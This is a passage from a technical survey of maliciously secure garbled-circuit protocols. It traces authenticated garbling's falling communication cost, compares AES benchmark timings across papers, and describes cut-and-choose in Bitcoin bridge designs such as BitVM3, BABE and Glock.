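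To get N private products, the parties make NB leaky ones and, as in cut-and-choose, deal them at random into N buckets of B, using a joint coin toss. The cheater wins only if it knows something about every product in at least one bucket. Its chance of winning has the same upper bound as a cheating garbler's in a batch where the evaluator opens half the copies, because a guess passes the check about as often as a bad copy stays closed in that batch. Wang and colleagues calculate that for s = 40, buckets of five are enough for circuits with at least 320 AND gates, buckets of four for at least 3,100, and buckets of three for at least 280,000. AES has 6,800 AND gates, so it needs buckets of four.

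The buckets here only keep the masks secret, because the equality test has already ruled out false products. In LEGO and in batches of circuits, buckets prevent false gates or circuits from changing the answer. The parties still deal the products into buckets at random, but they skip the other step of cut-and-choose, which is to open some at random and discard them.

The preprocessing doesn't depend on the function, so the parties can run it as soon as they have an upper bound on the number of gates. Wang and colleagues treat it as a replaceable module and note that other protocols, or even a partly trusted server, could supply the same shares. Most later improvements have replaced this module.

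### From 2,824 bits per gate to 261

With labels of κ = 128 bits and tags of s = 40 bits, the four encrypted rows of an AND gate take 3κ + 4s = 544 bits. The garbler leaves out the share r, because the evaluator can read it from the tag, and chooses the output labels so that the first row needs no label part. Each leaky product takes 5κ + 3s = 760 bits, so a bucket of three takes 2,280. The total of 2,824 bits is about 11 times the 256 bits of a semi-honest AND gate. Sending 40 garbled copies would take 10,240 bits per gate.

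In 2018 Katz, Ranellucci, Rosulek and Wang reduced both parts. They adapted half-gates, the technique behind the 256-bit semi-honest gate, to joint garbling. Heath explains it with the identity

x·y = (x XOR α)·y XOR (y XOR β)·α XOR α·β,

where α and β are the masks of x and y. The evaluator knows x XOR α and y XOR β, because these are the masked values. In each of the first two terms it therefore knows one factor, and the garbler can send a single string that the evaluator uses if this factor is 1 and ignores if it is 0. The preprocessing supplies the third term. Two strings of 128 bits replace the rows of the encrypted table.

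The 2018 protocol also removed the encrypted tags. The evaluator runs the whole circuit without checking anything and then sends the garbler all the masked values, which reveal nothing without the masks. The garbler replies with one hash of the tags for all the rows the evaluator used. This adds a round of messages, but each AND gate takes 2κ + 2 = 258 bits after the preprocessing.

The preprocessing then accounted for most of the traffic. In *Authenticated Garbling from Simple Correlations*, Dittmer, Ishai and colleagues put the 2018 protocol's total traffic at the size of 7.75 semi-honest garbled circuits in one version and 9.7 in another. The second version sends less after the parties have chosen the function. They attribute the largest share of the preprocessing traffic to making products by cut-and-choose.

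Their own protocols, published in 2022, use pseudorandom correlation generators instead. In a short setup, the two parties receive small, related random seeds. Each party then expands its seed into millions of correlated values without further messages. One such generator directly produces keys, bits and tags that satisfy M = K XOR bΔ. This reduces the communication per authenticated bit from 168 bits to an estimated 0.1 to 0.4 bits (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*). But security also depends on an additional assumption, learning parity with noise, which says that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when some of the equations are wrong.

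Using this generator for the authenticated bits alone would reduce the 2018 protocol to 2.5 garbled circuits. Authenticated products were harder to replace because, in 2022, generators could produce them only over large fields, not for single bits. Dittmer and colleagues found two ways around this limit without buckets.

The first converts products from a large field into products of bits, for a total of 2κ + 2s + 2 = 338 bits per gate in the direction with more traffic. The second avoids the large-field generator, which takes about 200 times as long per value as the generator for authenticated bits. It derives all the evaluator's mask shares from a much shorter random string, so the simpler generator can supply the mixed terms. This takes 2κ + 8s + 1 = 577 bits.

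The shorter string weakens the defence against selective failure, because the evaluator's shares are no longer independent of each other. A garbler who corrupts many gates might learn something from whether the evaluator stops. Dittmer and colleagues make the string long enough that shares are related only across large sets of gates, and a garbler who corrupts that many is almost certain to be caught. The evaluator also can't send its masked values to the garbler, as it does in the 2018 protocol, because the garbler could XOR together values in which the evaluator's shares cancel out and learn a relation between the true bits. The second protocol therefore goes back to encrypted tags.

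Cui and colleagues keep the short string but do without these tags. The parties garble the circuit twice, swapping roles the second time, and compare the values on every wire. A label already shows which masked value it belongs to, so it can replace a tag. Older protocols with reversed roles compared only the outputs and could leak one bit to a cheater. Checking every wire avoids this leak. Cui and colleagues also reduce the preprocessing traffic to two bits per gate in each direction.

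The total is 2κ + 5 = 261 bits per gate in each direction, 2% more than a semi-honest half-gates circuit sends in one direction. This comparison applies to connections that carry data at full speed in both directions at once, as most wired networks do. On a shared wireless channel, the two directions add up to 522 bits, so a second version that garbles the circuit once is better because it sends only about 300 bits in total.

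Newer generators produce products of single bits. *Pseudorandom Correlation Generators for Multiparty Beaver Triples over F2* (Miao, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) constructs one, and *FOLEAGE* (2025) reports more than 12 million products per second for two parties on one processor core. The products in *FOLEAGE* have no tags, so they don't replace authenticated products by themselves. Even a generator with tags could save little traffic, because the garbled circuit makes up nearly all the data that Cui and colleagues' protocol sends.

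### About one bit per gate

Further savings had to come from the garbled circuit itself. In early 2025, *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) extended the same group's semi-honest scheme, which sends one bit per gate. In that scheme, the garbler sends a short seed under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The evaluator expands the seed into many encrypted random bits and uses one additional bit per gate to assemble the garbled tables from them.

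In the version for malicious parties, the two parties each hold a share of the secret difference between labels, so the garbler no longer knows it. The garbler holds the labels for an all-zero input, and the evaluator holds those of the real computation. The parties use the encrypted values as commitments to check every gate. For an arbitrary circuit, the check adds at most one bit per gate, which brings the total to at most two. According to the talk abstract *(Authenticated) BitGC for (Active) Rate-One 2PC* (Wang, 2025), if the circuit consists of layers and each gate takes its inputs only from the layer before, the added traffic grows more slowly than the number of gates. The total per gate then approaches one bit.

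The table compares the protocols for κ = 128, s = 40 and buckets of three. It gives the traffic in the busier direction, except for Liu and colleagues' protocol, where it gives the total.

| Protocol | Buckets | Bits per AND gate | Value | Relative to a semi-honest half-gates circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 garbled copies | No | 80κ | 10,240 | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | 18κ + 13s | 2,824 | 11.0 |
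| Half-gates version, 2018 | Yes | 13κ + 8s | 1,984 | 7.75 |
| Dittmer and colleagues, short string | No | 2κ + 8s + 1 | 577 | 2.25 |
| Dittmer and colleagues, large-field products | No | 2κ + 2s + 2 | 338 | 1.32 |
| Cui and colleagues, roles reversed | No | 2κ + 5 | 261 | 1.02 |
| Liu and colleagues | No | at most 2 | 2 | 0.01 |

The scheme in the last row sends less data but requires more computation. Its homomorphic operations take far longer than the hash evaluations in the other protocols, although it avoids bootstrapping, the slowest step in general-purpose homomorphic encryption. It also needs stronger assumptions, namely that a lattice problem is hard and that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Wang described its practical speed as ongoing work. Kim, Li and colleagues have since developed other tools for garbling at this rate that compute on secret shares rather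 than encrypted data (*SIMD HSS and aHMAC from Interval Encoding with Application to One-Bit-Per-Gate Garbling*, 2026).

Li and Song (2026), in *Breaking the Ω(|C|κ) Barrier on Garbled Circuit Size*, reduced the size of garbled circuits using only hash functions, modelled as ideal. In all earlier schemes of this kind, raising the security level made every gate larger. In theirs, the size per gate grows only with the logarithm of the number of hashes an attacker can compute, and the security level affects a separate term that grows with circuit depth. They also give a version that is secure against malicious parties. The result is asymptotic and favours large, shallow circuits.

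Khambhati, Vural and colleagues (2025) call authenticated garbling the leading framework for malicious security in a fixed number of rounds. Their paper, *Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates*, makes further savings for particular computations by treating many AND gates as one unit. This larger gate takes a list of n bits and a list of m bits and outputs all nm pairwise products. Its traffic grows with n + m rather than nm, as long as the lists are short. Longer lists have to be split, which limits the saving to a factor proportional to log κ. The method suits integer and matrix multiplication, which consist largely of such products.

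### What the parties give up

In authenticated garbling, the evaluator has to help prepare every AND gate, while a cut-and-choose garbler can build all its circuits alone. This preprocessing takes several rounds of messages. Cui and colleagues count eight rounds of preprocessing for their protocol and two or three more for the computation, whereas semi-honest half-gates needs one round of preprocessing and two for the computation. On a slow connection, the number of rounds can matter more than the amount of data sent.

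The parties can avoid the extra rounds by sending more data. One of Dittmer and colleagues' protocols needs only one message in each direction once the correlated randomness is in place, but it sends eight times as much data as a semi-honest garbled circuit, compared with 40 times for an earlier protocol of this kind based on cut-and-choose. *Non-Interactive Secure Computation with Constant Communication Overhead* (Ishai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that random oblivious transfers prepared in advance are enough to keep communication within a constant multiple of the semi-honest protocol's, whatever the security level.

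Both parties also have to store and protect secrets until the computation ends, whereas a cut-and-choose evaluator needs no secret to inspect an opened copy. If the garbler learned ΔE, it could change any of its authenticated bits undetected. If the evaluator learned ΔG, it could decrypt the whole circuit, as in LEGO.

A cheating garbler can also prevent the evaluator from getting an answer. Cheating recovery gives the evaluator the correct result even if all but one of the copies it evaluates are bad. Authenticated garbling uses only one circuit, so a single corrupted row can force the evaluator to stop. The standard definition of security allows this.

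Finally, the checks convince only the two participants. In the four-bit example, the party that holds K = 0110 and Δ = 1011 can compute a valid tag for either bit, 0110 for 0 and 1101 for 1. An evaluator can't prove anything to a judge by showing such a tag, because the evaluator could have made it. With an opened copy, by contrast, anyone can rebuild the circuit from the revealed seed and see whether the garbler cheated, provided the garbler signed its commitments.

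## Measured running time and traffic

Designers can calculate the number of copies and the bits per gate, but running time also depends on processors, networks and programming. Most implementers compare programs by running the same small task, a single AES encryption in which one party holds the key and the other holds the 128-bit block. The security level below is 2^-40 unless stated otherwise.

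### From 19 minutes to one second

Pinkas, Schneider and colleagues ran the first AES benchmark in *Secure Two-Party Computation is Practical* (2009). Their program took 7 seconds between semi-honest parties and 1,114 seconds with protection against malicious parties, which used 160 copies. The protection therefore multiplied the running time by 159, almost exactly the number of copies.

Shelat and Shen reduced the time to 192 seconds in 2011. Kreuter, shelat and Shen (2012), in *Billion-Gate Secure Computation with Malicious Adversaries*, reached 1.4 seconds at the stricter level of 2^-80 by giving each party 256 processors. The processors could work in parallel because each can garble or check its own copy without waiting for the others. The total work was still large, at about six minutes of processor time per party if all the processors were busy throughout. In 2013 Frederiksen and Nielsen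 took 1.1 seconds at 2^-39, using graphics processors instead of a cluster.

Kreuter and colleagues were mainly interested in large circuits. Programs secure against semi-honest parties had already run circuits of a billion gates, but the largest circuit run with security against malicious parties was AES, with about 35,000 gates including XOR gates. Their system ran billion-gate circuits with malicious security. In their conference slides, they argue that malicious security adds almost nothing to the running time if the number of processors and the bandwidth grow in proportion to the security level. The parties still have to pay for the additional machines and traffic.

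shelat and Shen (2013), in *Fast Two-Party Secure Computation with Minimal Assumptions*, measured how much hardware and traffic this takes. They used 256 copies, the majority rule and 32 nodes of a Texas supercomputer, with 512 processor cores in all. Encrypting 1,024 AES blocks took 49 seconds and 74 gigabytes of traffic. Their largest circuit computed the edit distance between two strings of 4,095 bits, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. It had 5.9 billion gates, 2.4 billion of them not XOR gates, and took two and a half hours and 18 terabytes. Each party's input was only about half a kilobyte. For all the circuits they tested, communication took more than 60% of the time.

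### Why researchers concentrated on the number of copies

In *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, Lindell cites measurements of running time and traffic to justify his search for a protocol with fewer copies. In one implementation, garbled circuits accounted for over half of the running time for AES and 83% of the traffic. For a large edit-distance computation, making and evaluating the circuits took 99.999% of the time.

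Using fewer copies saves more time when circuits take up a larger share of the running time. Going from 125 copies to 40 removes about two thirds of the circuit work. This reduces the total running time by about a third if circuits take half of it, and by about two thirds if they take nearly all of it.

For functions with long inputs and few gates, other steps can matter more. Shelat and Shen ran the 2012 system on their own cluster, where it took 92 seconds for the 1,024 AES blocks. They cut this to 49 seconds, with the same number of copies, by replacing the mechanism that makes the garbler use the same input in every copy.

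### A single computation in 65 milliseconds

*Faster Secure Two-Party Computation in the Single-Execution Setting* (Wang, Malozemoff and Katz, 2017) reports the fastest cut-and-choose result for one computation without preprocessing. The protocol makes 40 copies and uses cheating recovery. It computed AES in 65 milliseconds, with one thread on each of two rented Amazon machines connected at 2.32 gigabits per second. It took 1.5 seconds at 200 megabits per second with a delay of 75 milliseconds.

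Part of the gain came from relaxing earlier protocols' requirement that the garbler use the same input in every evaluation copy and in the recovery step. Wang, Malozemoff and Katz noticed that the input in the recovery step only has to match the input in at least one evaluation copy. If all the outputs agree, they are correct because the matching copy's output is correct. If they disagree, cheating recovery supplies the answer. Enforcing this weaker condition takes far fewer slow public-key operations, and their number no longer grows with input length.

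Their measurements also revealed work that is missed when only encryptions are counted. Recombining the extra random bits that encode the evaluator's input takes only XORs, whose running time designers usually ignore. For a 4,096-bit input, these XORs alone took more than three seconds. Encoding the input in small chunks reduced that work by a factor of 51.

The running time on the fast connection, in microseconds, is roughly

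16 × (garbler's input bits) + 22.5 × (evaluator's input bits) + 20.3 × (output bits) + 4.4 × (AND gates) + 23,000.

For AES, with 128 bits for each input and for the output, this gives 60 milliseconds. The 6,800 AND gates take 30 milliseconds, and the fixed set-up of the oblivious transfers takes 23. The 4.4 microseconds per gate equals the time needed to send 40 garbled gates of 256 bits each at 2.32 gigabits per second. The network therefore limited the speed, and a faster processor would have helped little with large circuits.

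The largest test was a modular exponentiation with 1,024-bit numbers, the main operation in RSA encryption. Its 4.3 billion AND gates took 5.3 hours and 5.5 terabytes of traffic, or about 1,280 bytes per gate, compared with about 7,500 in shelat and Shen's edit-distance test. The garbled gates were of similar size in both systems, so the difference comes from using 40 copies instead of 256. The lower security level reduces the number of copies by a factor of 2, and cheating recovery reduces it by a factor of 3.2.

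### Batches and components

*Faster Malicious 2-party Secure Computation with Online/Offline Dual Execution* (Rindal and Rosulek, 2016) describes a protocol for parties who compute the same function repeatedly and can prepare in advance. In a batch of 1,024 AES computations between Amazon servers in the same region, each computation took 6.4 milliseconds, including 1.3 after the inputs were known. Each party sent about 1.6 megabytes per computation. However, the parties had to prepare the whole batch before they could use any of it, so the first answer took more than five seconds. In a batch of 32, each computation took 47 milliseconds.

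Kolesnikov and colleagues tested DUPLO, which checks components of adjustable size, on a single server that simulated a connection of one gigabit per second. Each party had 36 cores. Each AES computation in a batch of 1,024 took 17.9 milliseconds and used 1.6 megabytes of traffic. A single computation, with no batch to spread the checks over, took 380 milliseconds and used 13 megabytes.

DUPLO was much faster than Wang, Malozemoff and Katz's program on a large circuit with many identical parts. For a message authentication code over 1,024 blocks, which uses AES once per block, DUPLO took 15 seconds and the other program took 72 on the same server. On a simulated long-distance connection, DUPLO took 84 seconds and the other program took 10 minutes.

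### Authenticated garbling

*A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Wang, 2018) reports measurements of the 2017 version of authenticated garbling. Two Amazon machines with a 10-gigabit connection computed AES in 16.6 milliseconds. Preparing the authenticated bits and products took 10.9 milliseconds, garbling the circuit took 4.8, and computing on the actual inputs took 0.9. The garbler sent 3.4 megabytes, less than half the 8.7 megabytes that 40 garbled copies would require.

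These times leave out the set-up of the oblivious transfers, which took another 20 milliseconds. Wang omits it because it takes the same time in every protocol, but for a single AES computation it takes longer than everything else combined. He concludes that AES has become too small to be a useful benchmark and proposes larger tasks, such as sorting 4,096 32-bit numbers, which took 13.6 seconds.

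Authenticated garbling was slower in some tests. Between Virginia and Ireland, it took 1.36 seconds for a single AES computation, while the cut-and-choose program with 40 copies took 0.84, most likely because authenticated garbling's preprocessing needs more rounds of messages across the Atlantic. For the much larger SHA-256 circuit, authenticated garbling was faster, taking 2.4 seconds against 3.5. In batches of 1,024 on the fast connection, it took 6.7 milliseconds per AES computation, slightly longer than Rindal and Rosulek's 6.4.

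| Program | AES computations in batch | Machines and network | Time per computation | Megabytes sent in busier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinkas and colleagues, 2009 | 1 | Not comparable | 1,114 s | – |
| Kreuter and colleagues, 2012 (2^-80) | 1 | 256 processors per party | 1.4 s | – |
| Wang, Malozemoff and Katz, 2017 | 1 | 1 thread, 2.32 Gbit/s | 65 ms | 9.7 |
| Rindal and Rosulek, 2016 | 1,024 | Many threads, 10 Gbit/s | 6.4 ms | 1.6 |
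| DUPLO, 2017 | 1,024 | 36 cores per party, 1 Gbit/s | 17.9 ms | 1.6 |
| Authenticated garbling, 2017 | 1 | Many threads, 10 Gbit/s | 16.6 ms, without set-up | 3.4 |
| Authenticated garbling, 2017 | 1,024 | Many threads, 10 Gbit/s | 6.7 ms, without set-up | 2.6 |

### Comparing times from different papers

From 2009 to 2017, the time for one AES computation fell by a factor of about 17,000. The reduction from 160 copies to 40 explains only a factor of 4. The rest came from smaller garbled gates, faster oblivious transfer, processors with built-in AES instructions, better networks and better programming. Many of the same changes also sped up semi-honest programs, whose time for AES fell from 7 seconds in 2009 to 0.2 seconds in 2011.

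The same protocol can have very different running times in different tests. Rindal and Rosulek's program needed 6.4 milliseconds per AES computation on Amazon's machines and 28 on the DUPLO team's server, with the same batch size. Sending 1.6 megabytes alone takes 13 milliseconds at one gigabit per second. Wang, Malozemoff and Katz's program took 125 milliseconds on the DUPLO team's server, 65 in its authors' own test, and 42 in Wang's later test, which used a faster connection and left out the set-up. A twofold or threefold difference between figures from separate papers may therefore have nothing to do with the protocols. Tests in which one team runs all the programs on the same machines are better evidence, although the team usually knows how to tune its own program best.

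A benchmark also can't show that a program would withstand an attack. The researchers run both parties honestly, so a program that skipped one of its checks would give the same answers, slightly faster. Nor does the running time of the 65-millisecond program reveal the weakness in its commitments, which use the hash function SHA-1. These commitments are binding only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, and in 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two such files.

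### How much malicious security still costs

In December 2025, De Viti and colleagues wrote that maliciously secure garbled circuits remain "substantially more expensive" than semi-honest ones. Seven years earlier, Wang had concluded that the improved version of authenticated garbling was essentially as efficient as the best semi-honest protocol, but only "in the preprocessing model", which does not count the work of preparing authenticated bits and products.

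For his sorting test, Wang estimates that a semi-honest protocol would need about 0.5 seconds, since the circuit has 10 million AND gates and a garbler can process 20 million per second. The table compares this estimate with the measured times for the 2017 version of authenticated garbling.

| What the comparison includes | Authenticated garbling | Relative to 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Computation on the actual inputs | 1.0 s | 2 times |
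| The same, plus garbling the circuit | 6.5 s | 13 times |
| Everything except the initial set-up | 13.6 s | 27 times |

These ratios are rough because the semi-honest figure is estimated from garbling speed rather than measured. A semi-honest garbler could also build and send its circuit in advance, which would make the first comparison less favourable to authenticated garbling.

The improved version from 2018 has the same gap in traffic. According to Wang's calculations, one variant sends 0.22 megabytes for AES once the parties have chosen the function, the same as a semi-honest garbled circuit. Before that, it sends 2.5 megabytes of preprocessing data, so the total is about 12 times the semi-honest amount. Wang gives no running times for the improved version.

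Two banks that compute together every day can do the preprocessing overnight, so the time after the inputs arrive matters most to them. A buyer and a seller who meet only once have to wait for the preprocessing too. In their case, De Viti and colleagues' description fits the 2017 and 2018 protocols as well as it fits cut-and-choose.

The survey by De Viti and colleagues provides little evidence about newer protocols. It describes cut-and-choose as the way to secure garbled circuits against malicious parties and doesn't discuss authenticated garbling. Of the 25 protocols they measured, the only one based on garbled circuits was Yao's semi-honest protocol. Cui and colleagues' 2023 protocol brings traffic in each direction close to the semi-honest level, even with preprocessing included, so the survey's conclusion no longer holds for traffic on connections that carry data both ways at full speed.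 It may still hold for running time, depending on how long the parties take to expand their seeds, which a count of bits doesn't include.

Network bandwidth can also affect running time more than the type of security does. De Viti and colleagues timed the comparison of two arrays of numbers over connections limited to between 1 and 20 gigabits per second. When bandwidth was low, Yao's semi-honest protocol was slower than a three-party protocol that withstands one malicious party, because Yao's protocol uses garbled circuits, which require sending much more data.

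## Random opening in use: Bitcoin bridges and electronic voting

In 2025, several companies began designing systems that would use garbled circuits to protect real money. They returned to the oldest form of cut-and-choose, in which the evaluator opens whole circuits. Election systems have used random opening for longer, and ordinary voters do the checking.

### Why Bitcoin designers turned to garbled circuits

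A bridge locks bitcoin on the Bitcoin network so that the owner can use its value on another blockchain, for example as collateral for a loan on Ethereum. To release the bitcoin, the network needs information about what happened on the other chain, such as whether the borrower repaid. The borrower can supply a SNARK, a short proof that a long computation gave a certain result. However, Bitcoin's scripting language is so limited that checking one such proof would fill about 225 blocks, according to *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026). The bridges in use therefore rely on a group of custodians, most of whom must be honest, as *BitVM3* notes (Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

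The BitVM family of protocols moves the checking off the chain. A prover claims that its proof is valid, and a verifier uses the chain only to show that the claim is false. In BitVM2, the most advanced version before garbled circuits, such a dispute costs about $14,000 to $16,000 in transaction fees, so participants must lock up large deposits to cover it. In 2025, BitVM's developers announced a switch to garbled circuits. *Garbled circuits and BitVM3*, a post on a Bitcoin developers' forum, describes this approach as more than 1,000 times as efficient. The idea came from Jeremy Rubin's earlier Delbrag scheme.

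Designs of this kind go by the name BitVM3 and work as follows.

1. During set-up, the prover chooses a secret and garbles a circuit that checks proofs and outputs the secret only if the proof is bad. The verifier stores the garbled circuit, and a Bitcoin script records a hash of the secret.
2. To withdraw the bitcoin, the prover posts its proof with a Lamport signature. For each bit of the signed message, this kind of signature reveals one of two random strings fixed in advance. The same strings serve as the circuit's input labels.
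3. The verifier runs the circuit on its own computer. If the proof is bad, it obtains the secret and posts it, which stops the withdrawal.
4. If nobody posts the secret before a deadline, the prover receives the bitcoin.

Garg and colleagues put the cost of a dispute at about $38, at the fees of January 2026.

The verifier, who evaluates the circuit here, has no private input, so it needs no oblivious transfer and a selective-failure attack would reveal nothing. But it could lose money if the circuit is wrong, because a prover who garbled a circuit that never outputs the secret could post an invalid proof and take the bitcoin. The verifier must therefore be sure that the circuit is correct before anyone locks any bitcoin.

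### Why they open whole circuits

*SoK: BitVM with Succinct On-Chain Cost* (Chen, 2025) lists three ways to protect these designs against a malicious party: cut-and-choose, zero-knowledge proofs and fraud proofs on Bitcoin. Garg and colleagues consider a zero-knowledge proof of correct garbling infeasible for BitVM3 because the circuit has about 10 billion gates, about 3 billion of which need encrypted rows. Fraud proofs about the garbling use up the block space that the garbled circuit was meant to save.

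Authenticated garbling would fit poorly because its parties exchange masked bits and labels once the inputs are known, and in a dispute over money each of these messages would have to go on the chain before a deadline. Cut-and-choose does all its checking during set-up. If the evaluator finds a bad copy, it refuses to continue, and nobody has lost anything.

These protocols can also use the one-good-copy rule with almost no extra work. The script contains a hash of the secret, so an evaluator can recognise the right output and doesn't have to take a majority or recover the garbler's input when copies disagree.

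### BABE's smaller circuit

BABE, the protocol of Garg and colleagues, reverses the roles, so that the verifier garbles and the prover evaluates. The secret now shows that a proof is valid, because the verifier hides it with witness encryption, which only someone with a valid proof can decrypt. No efficient witness encryption exists for the complete check of a Groth16 proof, the common type of SNARK used here, but one does exist if the verifier already knows the first part of the proof, π1, when encrypting.

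One piece of the encrypted message, r·π1, can't be computed during set-up because π1 isn't known yet. The garbled circuit contains r, a random number chosen by the verifier, and computes r·π1 once the prover has its proof. The circuit must keep r private, because a prover who knew r could decrypt the secret without a proof.

Multiplying one point on an elliptic curve by r takes far less work than checking a whole proof. One copy needs about 22 MiB of material and takes 0.17 seconds to prepare, compared with roughly 41 GiB and almost six minutes for a BitVM3 circuit.

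A malicious verifier could garble the circuit wrongly and so prevent an honest borrower from getting the bitcoin back. To guard against this, the verifier makes n copies, each with its own r and secret, and the prover keeps e of them and has the rest, chosen at random, opened. The verifier then cheats successfully with probability 1/C(n, e), as in the one-good-copy protocols with a fixed split. The table shows several choices of n and e that give an error of 2^-40. The storage columns multiply the size of one copy by the number kept.

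| Copies made | Copies kept | BABE set-up | BABE storage | BitVM3 set-up | BitVM3 storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 10 | 6 s | 222 MiB | 1 h 29 min | 410 GiB |
| 181 | 7 | 9 s | 155 MiB | 3 h 24 min | 290 GiB |
| 307 | 6 | 14 s | 133 MiB | 5 h 43 min | 250 GiB |
| 2,268 | 4 | 1 min 37 s | 89 MiB | 41 h 2 min | 160 GiB |
| 18,756 | 3 | 12 min 31 s | 66 MiB | – | 120 GiB |

Garg and colleagues measured the BABE times with both parties on one machine with a laptop processor, so those times exclude network delays. They estimated the BitVM3 times by doubling the garbling time.

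All these choices involve making more than the minimum of 44 copies to keep fewer. Earlier protocols did this to reduce traffic between the parties, but here the main reason is to save block space. The prover knows that at least one of its kept copies is almost certainly good, but not which one, so the verifier has to post a set of input labels for every kept copy.

In BABE's test on the Bitcoin network, the dispute transactions used about 17 units of block space for each signed bit. Each additional kept copy requires labels for 509 more bits, which adds roughly $18 at the test's fees. By this estimate, a dispute costs about $90 with four kept copies and $200 with ten. Fees were low during the test and can be many times higher when the network is busy.

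Keeping three copies instead of four would save another $18 per dispute, but set-up would take almost eight times as long. Garg and colleagues choose four for BABE and seven for BitVM3, whose set-up would otherwise take days.

### Posting one set of labels for all copies

In *Glock*, Eagen (2025) combined cut-and-choose with secret sharing so that one set of labels on the chain is enough. Alpen Labs, where Eagen developed the design, explains the method in a technical note, *Efficient verifiable cut and choose for Glock*.

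The garbler takes the labels for different copies from a polynomial instead of choosing them independently, with a separate polynomial for each value of each input wire. Suppose there are three copies and the evaluator opens one. The garbler picks a straight line, say f(x) = 5 + 3x, and uses f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14 as the labels for 0 on some wire. If the evaluator opens the first copy, it learns that f(1) = 8. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it learns nothing about the other two labels. If the garbler later reveals f(2) = 11, the evaluator has two points on the line and can compute f(3) = 14 by itself.

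In general, the evaluator opens k copies and the polynomials have degree k. It takes k + 1 points to determine such a polynomial, so opening the copies leaves the evaluator one short. The garbler then reveals one more label for each wire, and the evaluator computes the labels for all the remaining copies. The polynomial for the opposite bit value stays one point short, so the evaluator can't run the circuit on a different input. (Actual systems calculate modulo a large prime, so that a set of k points gives no hint about the next one.)

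The evaluator also needs to know that the labels lie on a polynomial of the right degree, so the garbler publishes commitments to the coefficients and to every label. These commitments are points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together. The evaluator can therefore check that each label's commitment is the right combination of the coefficients' commitments without learning any of the values.

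The missing label reaches the evaluator through an adaptor signature.

1. The evaluator gives the garbler an unfinished signature, the number ŝ, for the transaction that the garbler will have to post.
2. The garbler can complete the signature only by adding the missing label: s = ŝ + label.
3. When the transaction appears on the chain, the evaluator subtracts ŝ from s and has the label.

The garbler therefore can't post its input without handing over the last share.

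The method treats the output the same way. In each copy, the label that indicates a bad proof is a different point on another polynomial g. The secret is g(0), which no copy contains. Opening k copies gives the evaluator k points of g, and running a single good copy gives it the last point it needs to compute g(0). With g(0), the evaluator can sign the transaction that defeats the false claim. Huang, Katz and Evans used shares as output labels in a similar way in 2013.

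The parties can save more block space by letting one wire carry a whole byte. The garbler then posts one signature for every eight bits, but it has to prepare 256 labels per byte instead of 16.

*Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete protocol built on this idea, with a working program. According to the paper, the protocol's use of block space doesn't depend on the number of garbled copies. Parties using it no longer need to make thousands of copies to keep four. They still have to store every copy they keep, so with 41 GiB circuits they have a reason to keep few.

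Garg and colleagues tested two ways to reduce BABE to one set of labels. In the first, the garbler publishes the XOR differences between the labels of one kept copy and those of the others, much as in soldering, and proves in zero knowledge that the differences are correct. This proof took more than 12 minutes for four kept copies, while the rest of the set-up took a minute and a half. The second uses polynomials, as in Glock, and added 33 seconds with 78 copies. The researchers had not yet connected this second version to real transactions.

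### A design that tried to do without random opening

The first protocol published under the name BitVM3 was supposed to make cut-and-choose unnecessary. Linus (2025), in *BitVM3*, replaced encrypted rows with arithmetic modulo N, a product of two large primes that only the garbler knows. Each gate had to satisfy four public equations. For an AND gate with labels a0 and a1, b0 and b1, and c0 and c1, the first two were

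a0^e · b0^e1 = c0 and a0^e · b1^e2 = c0 (mod N),

with small public exponents e, e1 and e2. The evaluator could check every gate of the circuit openly. The garbler would then disguise the labels by raising them to a secret power, and would need a zero-knowledge proof only for the inputs and outputs, about 2,400 exponentiations.

The manuscript now has a retraction notice on its first page. *A note on the security of the BitVM3 garbling scheme* (Futoransky, Larotonda and Barbara, 2025) gives small counterexamples in which the evaluator forges labels on input and output wires, and Eagen published a separate analysis. An evaluator who can forge the output label can make a valid proof appear invalid and block an honest withdrawal.

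Both products above equal c0, so b1^e2 = b0^e1. An evaluator who holds b0 can therefore already compute a power of b1, a label it should know nothing about. The design relied on it being hard to recover the labels from such powers.

Random opening would have missed this flaw, like the one Tate and Xu found in another garbling scheme, because even correctly built circuits have it. Cut-and-choose doesn't require gates with a structure that the evaluator can check, so designers can use ordinary garbling, whose security researchers have studied for decades. Linus, publishing as Robin Linus Woll, and five co-authors have since described BitVM3 as a general framework that works with different garbling schemes. They calculate total on-chain costs of about $9.

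Other designers have tried to shrink the circuit by changing the proof instead. Eagen's version of Glock combines a proof that only one chosen verifier can check with an unusual type of elliptic curve. According to Garg and colleagues, this reduces the garbled circuit to 12 megabytes, but many cryptographers don't accept the security of these curves, so nobody is pursuing that version in practice.

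### What is running in December 2026

BitVM2, which uses no garbled circuits, runs on several live networks and test networks. The garbled-circuit designs have got as far as published code and trial transactions on Bitcoin. In 2025, Blockworks' *BitVM3 promises cheaper Bitcoin bridges* reported that the developer Citrea was exploring Yao's garbling with cut-and-choose. It also quoted Alexei Zamyatin, co-founder of the rival project BOB, who thought garbled circuits needed "quite a bit more research" before they were practical.

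Babylon Labs presents BABE in its product documentation. It wants to let people borrow against bitcoin on Aave, a lending service on Ethereum, and took the plan to Aave's governance forum in October 2026. NewsBTC's *Aave's Native Bitcoin Plan Moves Forward, But Governance Has Questions* (2026) describes a request for comment, with a risk analysis and votes still to come. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Babylon's Active Bitcoin (BTC) Stake Falls to 5,401* (2026) still described the vaults and the link to Aave as planned. Alpen Labs released Mosaic's code in May 2026 for a network it had not yet launched.

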